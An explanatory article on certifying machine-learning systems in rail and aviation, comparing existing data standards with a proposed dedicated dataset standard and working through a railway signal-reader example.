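# Does safety-critical machine learning need its own dataset standard, and what should it require?

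## How certification works and why datasets trouble it

In machine learning (ML), a computer derives rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers want to use ML in safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill or injure people or do severe damage, because it can handle tasks that are hard to program explicitly, such as recognising a railway signal in a camera image. An authority must approve such a system before it enters service, but the standards used for approval are written for software whose behaviour people specify. One proposed solution is a dataset standard, a published document that sets requirements for how organisations specify, build, check and maintain datasets.

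### Certification, means of compliance and assurance levels

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable safety requirements. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), who reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, use a wider definition, under which any third party may give the written assurance. In civil aviation, the certifier is a public body, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States.

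The requirements are short and general. One of EASA's rules for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1309, demands among other things that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable. It does not specify how a manufacturer could show this for a flight computer with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. For that, the manufacturer uses a means of compliance, which is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement, and is usually an industry standard. For airborne software the standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the aircraft-industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, an international committee wrote it and both the FAA and EASA accept it. A manufacturer can therefore prepare one body of evidence for both authorities.

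The assurance level determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. It is a grade of required rigour, set by how bad a failure would be. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), which run from A, the highest, to D. Rail uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which run from 4, the highest, to 1. For example, DO-178C requires tests that run every statement in the code at DAL C, and a much more thorough kind of test, described below, at DAL A.

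Light signals keep trains a safe distance apart, so railway engineers place signalling at SIL 4. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Safran, Thales, the French railway SNCF and the car supplier Continental, roughly equates this level with DAL A. In its March 2024 guidance, Concept Paper Issue 02, EASA said it would not at first accept ML components containing items at DAL A or B, because operating experience and accepted methods for the hardest objectives were lacking. This would rule out ML components for airborne functions as critical as a railway signal.

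### Tracing a requirement to code and test

Suppose a requirement for a train states that the doors shall unlock only when the driver presses the release button and the speed is below 5 km/h. A programmer turns this into a single decision in the code with two conditions, one for the button and one for the speed. A tester then works from the requirement and tries three cases:

- button pressed at 3 km/h: the doors unlock
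- button pressed at 8 km/h: the doors stay locked
- button not pressed at 3 km/h: the doors stay locked

The first and second cases differ only in speed, and the first and third differ only in the button, so the tests show that each condition affects the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, which DO-178C requires at DAL A.

The engineers record every link from requirement to code and from code to test, so an assessor can follow the chain in either direction. The assessor can then find missing functions, where a requirement has no corresponding code, and code that no requirement calls for, which the engineers must justify or remove.

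### What changes when the behaviour comes from data

Reading a light signal does not fit this scheme. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a red signal looks like at dusk, in fog and through a wet windscreen. In supervised learning, engineers instead collect images and label each one with the correct answer, such as "red" or "green". The model is typically a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program runs an image through the formula, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes over many images, the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The engineers then freeze the weights and install the model. Picard and colleagues use this task as their test case. Their model receives one colour image and a box marking the signal, and returns an estimate of the signal's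 state.

Engineers need three separate sets of labelled images to develop a neural network. They use the training set to fit the network's weights and the validation set to tune choices that the training program does not make, such as the number of layers. They hold back the test set to measure final performance. With 10,000 images, a split might be 7,000, 1,500 and 1,500. The sets are kept separate because a network can reproduce the labels of its training images perfectly and still fail on new ones.

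The requirement "report red when the signal shows red" is hard to trace through the finished network. Engineers can trace and test the program that runs the network, because it is ordinary code, a long series of multiplications and additions. But that code is the same for every image. The weights are what separate red from green, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that these have no meaning a human can read, which limits any direct link from a requirement to the part that fulfils it. Coverage is uninformative too, because every neuron takes some part in processing every input. Almost any single photograph can therefore reach 100% coverage, where the door code needed three well-chosen cases, and reaching it doesn't show how the network will handle the next photograph.

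In machine learning, the data determines much of what requirements and code determine in conventional software. Picard and colleagues compare the role of data in ML to that of binary code in a conventional system, and add that the dataset may be the entire specification when people can define the desired behaviour only through examples. Tambon and colleagues likewise conclude that the concept of a specification must expand to include the data and the learning process. Regulators agree on this point. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

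The same data collection also supplies the test set, which is the main source of performance figures for an ML system. A single gap can therefore weaken both training and testing. If nobody photographed signals in snow, the system can't learn from snowy images, and a test set drawn from the same collection won't expose the fault, so the measured score stays high. Testers of conventional software have some protection against this because they work from a written requirement that is separate from the code.

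### Operating conditions, representativeness and completeness

Whether snow belongs in the dataset depends on where the system is meant to work. Engineers specify this in the operational design domain (ODD), which covers conditions such as light, weather, place and speed. The idea came from the car industry. EASA defines an ODD as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution. The definition also includes the dependencies between parameters, because the permitted range of one may change with the value of another. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into those outside the product (rain, brightness), those of the product itself (altitude, angle of attack) and those of its health, such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails.

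Their example is an ML component for takeoff whose ODD has just two parameters. The engineers specify speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft, however, can exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the design has to exclude these aircraft, or the specification lacks a requirement and the range met in operation extends to, say, Mach 0.5. There is also too little takeoff data from below sea level to train the model, so the engineers restrict it to altitudes of 0 feet and up, and the rest of the component has to handle lower altitudes.

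A dataset can match an ODD in two ways. Representativeness is the degree to which it shows conditions in the proportions met in operation. Completeness, or coverage, is the degree to which it contains enough examples of every condition in the ODD, whatever their proportions. EASA treats these as separate properties and lets the developer define "enough" in its data quality requirements. EASA's definitions may still change, since it published a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance in June 2026. Picard and colleagues combine the two properties, treating a dataset as complete if it is representative of all foreseeable conditions.

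An invented example shows why the distinction is worth keeping. A signal reader works in four conditions. Its developer wants at least 200 images of each and has two test sets of 10,000 images to choose from.

| Condition | Share of operation | Images in set A | Images in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| Dry night | 25% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Rain | 4.9% | 490 | 2,500 |
| Snow | 0.1% | 10 | 2,500 |

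Set A is perfectly representative but incomplete, because it has only ten images of snow. A model that misreads one snow image in ten would still get all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the developer would see no errors on snow. Set B is complete but unrepresentative. If the model's error rates are 1% on dry days, 2% on dry nights, 4% in rain and 10% in snow, its average error would be 4.25% on set B but about 1.4% on the railway.

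Set B is easier to fix than set A. An engineer who knows the shares in the second column can reweight the results from set B and recover the 1.4%, but no calculation can replace the snow images missing from set A. Picard and colleagues recommend that the classes a system must tell apart appear in the same proportions as in operation, but they accept justified departures, such as one that biases the system towards safety.

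### The life of a dataset

Specification comes first. In the railway case, the system must work "day and night", and the engineers have to turn that phrase into something measurable, such as a range of light levels or sun elevations. Many other features, such as the tilt of the track, the vibration of the camera and the rain, are not in the system's requirements. Picard and colleagues find these by following the light from the signal to the sensor and asking what could alter the image on the way.

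The engineers then collect images, preferably with the camera that trains will carry or a very similar one, and may add synthetic images where real ones are scarce. Next they prepare the data by converting units, filling in missing values and deciding how to handle outliers. Mistakes here can be hard to find. EASA gives the example of a Fahrenheit temperature recorded among Celsius values, which can fall inside the ODD and look like good data. Before or after preparation, people or software label the data according to written rules. A developer who hires an outside firm to do the labelling must specify the quality required.

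Splitting the images into training, validation and test sets is easy to get wrong. A camera on a moving train records long runs of almost identical frames. If frames from the same approach to a signal are split between the training and test sets, the model is tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on. This is called data leakage, which means that information from the test set reaches the training process and makes the measured performance too high.

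The use stage covers training, tuning and testing, and the dataset's lifecycle continues after it. EASA expects developers to identify what data to record in service, partly to check that their assumptions about the ODD still hold. Suppose the railway replaces its old signal lamps with LEDs. Light level, weather and train speed all stay within their specified ranges, but the images change, so the ODD needs a new parameter and the dataset needs new examples. The developer then has to know which models used the older version. This requires traceability, the ability to follow a data item back to its source and requirement, and forward to the models that used it. The developer retires the dataset by deleting the data when they are obsolete.

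### Two questions and four positions

The dispute over a dataset standard is about both whether a separate standard is needed and what it must contain. An engineer could accept strict rules on coverage, labels and test sets but still want them added to an existing aviation or railway document.

In 2020, Picard and colleagues found no agreed standard or regulation on datasets for certified ML systems. They want a standard dedicated to datasets and drafted the basis of one. Others would put the dataset rules in each sector's own ML standard, as SAE International and EUROCAE have done for aviation in the draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which EUROCAE (2026) still listed as under development. A third group favours one dataset standard for all sectors, on the grounds that a mislabelled image or a leaky test set does the same damage in a train as in an aircraft. A fourth view is that authorities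 should judge the finished system by its behaviour, not by how its developers handled their data. This is close to the FAA's complaint that the aviation draft dwells on development processes.

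## Why existing standards for safety-related data do not fit

Safety engineers managed data long before machine learning. An airliner navigates with a database of runways and waypoints, and a rail signalling computer holds a description of the tracks and signals it controls. Standards for such data already exist, so Picard and colleagues considered whether makers of ML systems could use them. They examined one aviation standard and one rail standard, and looked more briefly at a document for road vehicles. They concluded that the existing rules are useful for ML datasets but not sufficient.

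### Aeronautical databases

The aviation standard is DO-200B, known in Europe as ED-76A. It applies to databases that can affect safety, on the ground or in the air, such as the navigation database in a flight management system. Before a runway's coordinates reach that system, several organisations may copy, convert and repackage them, and any of them could introduce an error. DO-200B guards against this with three sets of requirements:

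- Data quality requirements cover accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness, completeness, format and "assurance level", which in this standard means confidence that nothing has corrupted the data.
- Data processing requirements cover the procedure itself, version control, staff competence, the qualification of software tools and cybersecurity.
- Quality management requirements cover the reviews, audits and checks that confirm the quality of the data and show that staff followed the procedure.

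DO-200B defines data quality as the level of confidence that the data meet the user's requirements, and it leaves the user to set those requirements, such as how accurate a runway position must be. Picard and colleagues stress that people can learn nothing about the data themselves from compliance, because the standard governs only the handling of data between their origin and end use. A company could follow DO-200B perfectly and still deliver an unsuitable database if its customer had asked for the wrong accuracy.

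The FAA's advisory circular *AC 20-153B* accepts DO-200B as one means of compliance for equipment with an installed aeronautical database. ED-76B has since succeeded the edition that Picard and colleagues examined. According to EUROCAE's *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024), it still covers the processing of aeronautical data and is intended for organisations seeking approval of their processing methods.

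### Railway configuration data and road vehicles

The railway standard, EN 50128, is mainly about software, but it has a chapter on "application data". Railways often install the same approved program in many places and use these data to configure it for each one. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, has replaced EN 50128 with *Railway Applications* (2023), which gives the example of a door control unit. The data specify how long the warning sound lasts and the delay before the doors close.

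Both editions require a preparation plan that ensures the data are complete, correct and compatible with each other and with the program. At SIL 3 and SIL 4 they also highly recommend formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that the data have some required property. Picard and colleagues cite a project that did this for a description of track equipment. One such property was that every track area is reachable from every other. They note that these proofs are feasible because the data are highly organised. Photographs of signals have no comparable structure.

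EN 50128 had almost nothing on machine learning. It mentioned AI only as a way to predict and correct faults and to plan maintenance, and only for software at the lowest integrity level.

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), comes closer to the problem. ISO first published it in 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448 and made it a full standard in 2022. The older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, whereas SOTIF covers dangers that arise without any fault, such as when a working emergency-braking camera does not recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain.

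This is a typical way for an ML system to fail, but Picard and colleagues found that the 2019 document is written at the level of the whole system. On data, it recommends only that developers build their collection and learning system to safety standards and take care to reduce unintended bias or distortion, and it has no rules on how to do so. A year later, Tambon and colleagues similarly found no strict criteria in SOTIF for typical ML problems, such as inputs unlike anything in the training data.

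### Four differences between a database and a training set

Picard and colleagues base their case on four differences between ML datasets and the data that the aviation and railway standards cover.

One reason existing standards do not fit is that a training set shapes the system's behaviour itself. In a conventional system, data feed a program that people wrote, and the program limits the effects of the data. If an engineer enters 30 seconds instead of 3 as the closing delay of a train door, the door stays open too long. It still cannot open at 80 km/h if the code prevents this, and an assessor can confirm that from the code without looking at the settings. Picard and colleagues point out that engineers can verify some properties of a conventional system in this way. A neural network's code does not provide such limits. If the training images of red signals in fog are labelled "green", the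 model will probably learn to report green in fog.

This difference is partly one of degree. Application data can carry a lot of the logic in a railway system. According to CENELEC, for example, they may implement the signalling principles of an interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting train movements. Picard and colleagues accept that a database can strongly determine behaviour, but argue that the range of possible behaviours still comes from code that people can read.

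Another difference is that requirements on training data are hard to derive from the function. Picard and colleagues use an airport map to show how easy this is for a database. The precision required of the runway positions follows from the precision required of the aircraft's trajectory and from the algorithm that computes it. To use invented figures, if the trajectory may be wrong by 5 metres and the algorithm can add up to 3, the map may contribute at most 2. An engineer can work this out before collecting any data. No similar calculation gives the number of foggy images that a signal reader needs, because its algorithm is itself learned from the training images.

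Engineers can, however, estimate by experiment how much data they need. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of US experts recommends collecting some data, training a model on growing portions of it and plotting accuracy against the amount of data. Suppose the error rate is 4% with 10,000 images and 2% with 40,000. If it keeps halving each time the dataset quadruples, an error rate of 0.5% will take 640,000 images. The developer can put this figure in a specification, but the trend may not continue, and the figure doesn't identify which images to collect. The committee wants designers to specify how the data must vary as well as how much is needed, and the first gap in its research agenda is the need for better tools for specifying data requirements.

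Completeness also means something different for a database than for an image dataset. For a database, the requirement can be a simple statement, such as "all runways and taxiways of all airports in France", which a checker can compare with an official list. For an image dataset, Picard and colleagues argue that the input space is usually infinite, so a statistical criterion has to replace strict completeness. The number of possible digital images is actually finite, but it is too large for the difference to matter in practice. A small colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, each with 256 possible levels, which allows about 10⁷²²⁴⁷ different images. Most of these are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the meaningful ones.

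Finally, the dataset may itself be part or all of the specification. A checker can find a wrong coordinate in a runway database by comparing it with the survey, but when the dataset is the specification, a wrong label is a wrong requirement, and there is no higher document to compare it with.

This may not fully apply to railway signals. The railway's rules define what each signal means independently of any photograph, and Picard and colleagues themselves want developers to validate every image and label against the specification before training, which requires a specification outside the dataset. But the rules do not define what a red signal looks like in every image, so the dataset still has to supply part of the specification. The National Academies committee goes further and describes the specification of any learned component as a set of training examples. It adds that such a specification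 is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the model will respond sensibly to inputs between its training examples.

### A new standard or a supplement

These differences show that DO-200B is not enough for ML datasets, but not that the missing rules need a separate document. Picard and colleagues call the general approach of the older standards "overall relevant and applicable", and their draft extends DO-200B's classes of quality and processing requirements. A committee could publish the same additions as a supplement. Aviation already has supplements to DO-178C for techniques such as model-based development and formal methods.

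Applying DO-200B's seven data qualities to images of railway signals gives an idea of how much carries over.

| Quality in DO-200B | In a runway database | In a set of signal images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Position agrees with the survey | Label agrees with the signal's real state |
| Resolution | Coordinates have enough decimal places | Signal fills enough pixels |
| Assurance level | Nothing has corrupted the coordinates | Nothing has corrupted the images or labels |
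| Traceability | Records identify the survey | Records identify the train, camera and date |
| Timeliness | Database includes recent changes to runways | Dataset includes new types of signal |
| Format | Flight management system can read the file | Training program can read the file |
| Completeness | Database contains every runway on a list | Dataset has enough examples of every condition, but no list of images exists |

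Most of these qualities need only a change of detail, and completeness alone needs a new kind of criterion. The list also has gaps, which Picard and colleagues fill by adding representativeness and bias, the absence of outliers, and redundancy. For data processing, they add the size of the dataset relative to the complexity of the model, the labelling process, and the division into training, validation and test sets. These additions are substantial but fit the structure of DO-200B, which favours a supplement to that standard.

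The scope of DO-200B is a stronger reason for a separate document. The FAA circular applies to equipment with an installed aeronautical database, but a set of training images is not installed in the aircraft, only the weights derived from it. A supplement would therefore have to change what DO-200B governs as well as what it requires. DO-200B also relies on users to determine their own data requirements, which is the hardest part of the work for a training set. A supplement that only improved the processing rules would not help developers decide which conditions to cover or how many examples to collect.

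Railway engineers would face a similar problem if they tried to extend their rules for application data to neural networks. The rules require engineers to confirm that the data are correct, for example by comparing a door delay with the value the operator asked for. A network's weights resemble application data because they are parameter values loaded into generic code, but a single weight has no correct value to compare it with. CENELEC classes ML among the techniques for designing a software architecture, not as application data.

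Picard and colleagues therefore make a strong case for new requirements but a weaker one for a new standard. The choice between a supplement and a separate document depends largely on which committees would write it and which authorities would accept it, so the four differences do not settle the choice.

### What replaced EN 50128

The current railway standard is EN 50716, which CENELEC published in November 2023 to replace EN 50128 and EN 50657, the standard for software on board trains. CENELEC set 30 October 2026 as the latest date for withdrawing conflicting national standards.

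The new standard covers machine learning but mainly advises against it. A table of architecture techniques lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as not recommended at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and none of the combinations of techniques approved for these levels includes machine learning. For Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, the table gives no recommendation either way.

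An annex explains the reasons, and its account of the problem is close to that of Picard and colleagues. It states that developers of ML do not break system requirements down into traceable software components, and that the training data are likely to represent the possible inputs incompletely. CENELEC then lists four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving, with existing techniques or with those under development:

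- ensuring that the training data are complete and accurate enough
- verifying the trained software, whose structure engineers cannot analyse
- validating that the model has learned the correct function
- dealing with adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an image cause a wrong answer, and with the lack of causal relations between input and output

The annex's goal for data is a training set with enough cases to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that a situation missing from the set will occur in practice. This is the kind of statistical criterion that Picard and colleagues wanted in place of strict completeness. But the annex does not give a probability or a method for estimating one, and it is guidance rather than a set of requirements.

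A dataset standard would address only part of the problem in rail, because only one of the four listed challenges is mainly about data. Even with perfect rules for datasets, engineers would have to verify the trained model and defend it against adversarial inputs before CENELEC had reason to change its recommendation. CENELEC thinks the existing techniques for high-integrity software will need to be "supplemented and enhanced", but it does not expect ML to replace them.

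A revision now under way will not fill the gap. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page for the draft amendment of April 2026, describes the changes as broadly editorial. The amendment would introduce no new technical requirements, and it repeats the warning about training data. Its new guidance mostly covers AI in support tools, such as programs that generate code or test cases. The stated reason for this caution is that standards for AI in safety-critical fields like rail are still at an early stage, with no mature, widely accepted ones for verifying such systems. Publication is planned for April 2027.

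### The claim of a gap since 2020

Picard and colleagues wrote that no agreed standard or regulation covered datasets for certified ML systems, but they had not attempted a complete survey. For example, they left out the general data-quality standards ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024, which Tambon and colleagues mention as the basis for an attempt to certify databases at three organisations. They also did not discuss the data safety guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. That guidance would not have met the need, because a more recent edition still lists further material on machine learning among its planned improvements.

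The review by Tambon and colleagues supports the 2020 claim. They found no published standard specifically on ML certification. ISO's AI committee had published seven standards and was working on 22 more, but the ones the reviewers looked at gave overviews without detailed specifications or risk levels. But the two papers are not fully independent, since both came out of DEEL, a French and Canadian research project on dependable and explainable learning, and Thales companies took part in both.

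The National Academies committee found in 2025 that guidance had progressed but that ML in safety-critical systems still needed new standards, regulations and testing methods. It wanted both general rules and rules for particular sectors. This claim is broader than that of Picard and colleagues, and it doesn't single out datasets. The committee's picture of existing standards was partly out of date. Its list of common safety standards for which ML safeguards are being developed includes EN 50128, which EN 50716 had already replaced. The list omits the aviation draft ED-324 and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles and was published in December 2024.

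In the 2026 doctoral research paper *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe argues that ISO 26262 does not readily accommodate ML, that SOTIF still lacks explicit support for dataset management after its 2022 revision, and that DO-178C has the same limitation. Rabe's survey of development methods found that researchers, too, have paid much less attention to dataset management than to training and verifying models. In response, Rabe proposes a formal way to link data items to the ODD.

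Rabe's description of these standards is fair, but all three are older documents written mainly for conventional software or for whole vehicles. The paper does not mention ISO/PAS 8800 or ED-324, which both contain rules for datasets, and it cites EASA guidance from 2021, three years before Issue 02 of that guidance. The paper is therefore good evidence that the established car and aviation standards have not incorporated dataset management, but it does not show that these sectors have no dataset rules.

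## The proposal for a dedicated standard built on three documents

Picard and colleagues want engineers to design, specify and verify a dataset like any other part of a train or aircraft. Their proposal divides this work among three documents:

- The Dataset Definition Standard (DDS) contains general rules for the datasets of any ML system, such as keeping the training and test sets apart.
- The Dataset Requirement Specification (DRS) lists what one system's dataset must contain, such as the share of images taken at night.
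- The Dataset Verification Plan (DVP) gives a procedure for checking each requirement in the DRS.

Only the DDS is a standard in the usual sense. A standards body could publish it once, and each project would then write its own DRS and DVP. The same seven engineers published a draft of it as *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020). Picard and colleagues think the ML community and the standards bodies should ideally write the final standard together.

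The proposal's main attraction is that it gives ML testing a written reference separate from the data, like the one testers of conventional software have. If a DRS written before collection requires 200 images of snow and nobody collected any, a count reveals the gap, even if the model scores 99% on the test set. An assessor can also question the requirement itself, such as whether 200 images are enough, without understanding the network. Because the developers set the criteria in advance, they can't choose criteria that their data happen to meet.

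### A signal reader at SIL 4

The railway system in the test case takes over the train driver's task of recognising the state of the light signal that applies to the train. It uses a camera so that the railway does not have to alter its tracks and signals. Because signalling is at SIL 4, the design has two redundant channels. Picard and colleagues chose this case because it combines a fairly simple task with complex surroundings, where the weather varies and a signal may be damaged or partly hidden.

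The task is still harder than telling red from green. *FRSign* (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020) presents a large set of French signal images, including one type of panel whose eight lamps can show up to 18 states.

*FRSign* also shows why a developer needs a specification. Its images came from a train that ran twice a month between Villeneuve-Saint-Georges and Montereau, near Paris, and the researchers kept the seven types of panel that it recorded most often (page reproduced in Pagetti's 2022 slides, *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*). This is reasonable for a research dataset, but a developer who trained a signal reader on it would have no mountain scenes and no examples of the rarer panels. Picard and colleagues call the use of off-the-shelf data common but bad practice.

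Under the proposal, three experts build the dataset together. The application expert knows the operating conditions, the certification standards and the consequences of each error, and is mainly responsible for making the dataset representative. The acquisition system expert knows the camera and anything that can alter an image before the model receives it, such as compression. The machine learning expert knows the DDS, adapts it to the application, and is responsible for the dataset's size, its split and the consistency of its labels.

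Each specialist can catch mistakes the others would miss. A signalling engineer might know that a low sun behind a signal makes it hard to read, but not that the camera's compression blurs small lamps. A machine learning engineer might split the images correctly without knowing that some panels appear only on mountain lines.

None of the three experts is an independent assessor, however. The DDS separates the people who build the test set from those who build the training set, but it does not provide for outside review. In its note *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the French rail safety authority EPSF expects an applicant to describe both the project's internal double-checking and a second check by an independent third party. A standard for SIL 4 functions would need a similar rule, because the three experts decide which conditions matter and also write the tests.

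### From a general rule to a program

Picard and colleagues publish one check in full. It covers the height of the sun, which affects a signal reader because it changes the shadows in the image and can cause flare. They do not explain every link between the check and the DDS, but the two documents together show how a general rule becomes a test.

The process starts with two rules in the DDS. Developers must identify the variables that describe the ODD, and they must evaluate performance with conditions represented in the proportions expected in operation. Neither rule mentions the sun, but an appendix to the DDS lists environmental conditions for the railway case and suggests measuring the sun's position by its elevation, the angle between the sun and the horizon.

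The experts then write a requirement for this system in the DRS. They could use the routes and timetables to work out how much running time falls within each range of sun elevation. The resulting histogram might specify that 20% of images have the sun between 0° and 15° above the horizon. The DRS also sets a tolerance, which is 0.1 in the published example.

The DVP turns the requirement into a program. For each image, the program reads the GPS position and the time, calculates the sun's elevation with an astronomy library and adds the image to the matching band of a histogram. It then compares the finished histogram with the one in the DRS. The dataset passes if the error in each band is no more than 10%.

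This check works only if the camera saves the position and time with every image. The model does not need this information, so a crew might not record it unless asked. That is why Picard and colleagues insist that the DVP exist before the dataset.

A later aviation project, described in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), had this problem with a dataset for detecting runways. The dataset combined synthetic images with frames from real landing videos, many of them from YouTube. The synthetic images came with the distance to the runway, but the real ones had only the time left until landing. The researchers used time in place of distance and could compare only the shapes of the two distributions.

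Some requirements need a human inspector, for example to judge whether dirt on the windscreen hides a lamp. In these cases the DVP has to specify how to choose the sample, what counts as a pass, which tools to use and what skills the inspectors need. Picard and colleagues prefer automated checks where possible, because they can cover every image and be rerun after each new round of collection.

### Two readings of a 10% tolerance

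Picard and colleagues do not define "error" in the sun-elevation check, so its 10% tolerance can be read in two ways. Suppose the DRS specifies a share of 20% for low sun and the dataset has 23%. The dataset passes if the tolerance is 10 percentage points, because the difference is only 3 points. It fails if the tolerance is a relative error of 10%, because 3 is 15% of 20. The published program omits the contents of the function that makes the comparison, so it does not show which reading is correct.

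An invented dataset shows how much depends on the answer.

| Sun elevation | Specified share | Observed share | Difference in percentage points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the horizon | 30% | 31% | +1 | +3% |
| 0° to 15° | 20% | 23% | +3 | +15% |
| 15° to 40° | 42% | 46% | +4 | +10% |
| Above 40° | 8% | 0% | −8 | −100% |

If the tolerance is measured in percentage points, every band is within it and the dataset passes, even though it has no images with a high sun. Any band with a specified share of 10% or less could be empty and still pass.

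Relative error would expose the empty band, but it is too strict for rare conditions. If a band's specified share is 0.1%, a dataset of 10,000 images should have ten in that band, and a relative tolerance of 10% allows only nine, ten or eleven. A random sample of the railway's operation would fall outside this range about 64% of the time.

A verifiable rule therefore has to define the unit of the tolerance, set a minimum number of examples for each band, and specify what counts as one example. A train that waits at a signal for ten minutes and records ten frames per second adds 6,000 almost identical images to one band. Counting separate approaches to a signal, rather than individual images, would avoid this.

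A better requirement might state that each band's share of approaches must be within two percentage points of the specified share, and that each band must contain at least 300 approaches. Two engineers who applied this rule to the same dataset would get the same result, though they could still disagree about whether 300 approaches are enough for safety.

The ambiguity is easy to correct, but it is visible only because Picard and colleagues wrote the check as a program, which is a good argument for the DVP. A requirement to "cover sun positions adequately" would leave much more room for disagreement, and nobody would notice the problem until an assessor and a developer reached different conclusions.

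### The 44 recommendations

The published DDS has 44 recommendations, of which 25 cover collection, 13 cover labelling and 6 cover the division into training, validation and test sets. Although they are called recommendations, Picard and colleagues expect developers of critical systems to comply with all of them, and 39 use "must" or "shall".

| Stage | Topic | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
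| Collection | Representativeness | 7 | Define the ODD and the variables that describe it. Collect data with equipment as close as possible to that used in operation. |
| Collection | Traceability | 2 | Be able to restore or regenerate any data used to train or test a model. |
| Collection | Accuracy and precision | 2 | Identify differences between the collection equipment and the operational equipment, and estimate their effects. |
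| Collection | Reliability | 2 | Remove outliers. Assess the reliability of data sources. |
| Collection | Consistency | 4 | Write down the constraints that the data must satisfy, and check them. |
| Collection | Integrity | 6 | Justify and log every change, and trace it to a user. |
| Collection | Unintended bias | 2 | Specify the dataset rigorously before collecting data. Check compliance afterwards. |
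| Labelling | Accuracy | 1 | Have experts check the labels on a representative subset. |
| Labelling | Consistency | 6 | Label the same object identically. Preferably label ambiguous data by hand. |
| Labelling | Annotation bias | 6 | Assign data to annotators at random. Make an extra check when a series of items has the same label. |
| Splitting | Building the sets | 3 | Keep the training and test sets from overlapping. Keep the test set secret until the model has been fully validated. |
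| Splitting | Independence | 3 | Avoid redundant data between the training and test sets. Use a statistical formula for the size of the test set. |

Some of these rules are easy to verify. A program can find files that appear in both the training and test sets, and a digital fingerprint of each file can reveal unauthorised changes. Others depend on judgement. The DDS requires developers to represent each operating situation "sufficiently", without specifying a number, and to use collection equipment "as close as possible" to the equipment used in operation.

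The DDS is vague partly because it was written for every kind of ML system. Picard and colleagues say they made it generic by stating abstract rules or by covering every type of data found in embedded systems. An abstract rule can apply to both a signal reader and a runway detector, but it can't specify how many images of fog each one needs. That number has to be set in the DRS. Two companies could therefore follow the same DDS and build datasets of very different quality, depending on how demanding their experts were. A dedicated standard would require experts to write down their decisions, but wouldn't by itself ensure that they made good ones.

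Cappi and colleagues require performance test data to include each operating condition in the proportion expected in service. For training data, they allow developers to over-represent rare, difficult or critical situations, such as takeoff and landing for an aircraft, because the model can learn more from them. If a railway operates in snow 0.1% of the time, snowy images could make up 10% of the training set, but should make up about 0.1% of the set used to measure overall performance.

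The earlier version of the DDS that Picard and colleagues quoted called for representativeness in the learning phase too, so a developer who wanted more snow in the training set had to justify adding it. The published version is better because it treats such additions as a normal part of training.

Such a test set may contain hardly any snow, so the DDS also suggests extra tests for difficult cases, such as images with noise or poor visibility. Developers "may" add these tests, but for a SIL 4 signal reader, separate tests in snow and fog would need to be compulsory.

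The two documents are not always consistent. Picard and colleagues want developers to validate every pair of image and label before training. The published DDS requires experts to check only a representative subset, on the grounds that checking all of a large dataset is often tedious and costly. There are also editing errors. One rule on access rights refers readers to a section on traceability but gives the number of the rule on operational proportions. A developer who must prove compliance with every rule needs correct references, even if an engineer can guess what was meant.

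### Innocuity

A model can learn something dangerous even from a dataset that contains enough correctly labelled images of every condition. Picard and colleagues therefore require "innocuity", which means that the dataset must specify only the intended function, or the developers must show that anything else it specifies does not reduce safety. This resembles the practice in conventional software of removing or justifying code that no requirement calls for.

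Cappi and colleagues illustrate unintended bias with a set of cat and dog photographs. All the cats are indoors next to a food bowl, and all the dogs are outdoors against a green background. A model could separate the two groups by detecting the bowl. Whether this is a fault depends on the task, because a bowl would be useful evidence for detecting animals that are eating.

The same thing could happen with railway signals if most images of red signals came from a station with a large roof and most images of green signals came from open country. The model might learn to report red when the roof is in the image and green when it isn't. It would then report green for a red signal in open country. All the labels would be correct, and the sun-elevation histogram could match the DRS exactly.

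Picard and colleagues give no check for innocuity and do not explain why. They probably omitted it because a checker would have to look for an unlimited number of unwanted patterns, since no dataset comes with a list of everything a model might learn from it. Engineers can compare the labels with features they have recorded, and might discover that 95% of the images taken under a roof show red. They cannot do this for a feature that nobody thought to record, such as a reflection on the windscreen.

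The effect also depends on the model. One network may rely on the station roof while another, trained on the same images, relies on the lamps. A DVP limited to the dataset can reveal a suspicious pattern but not whether the model will use it. The DDS requires automatic detection of bias in the training data, but it gives no method and notes that bias is generally very hard to find by looking at data.

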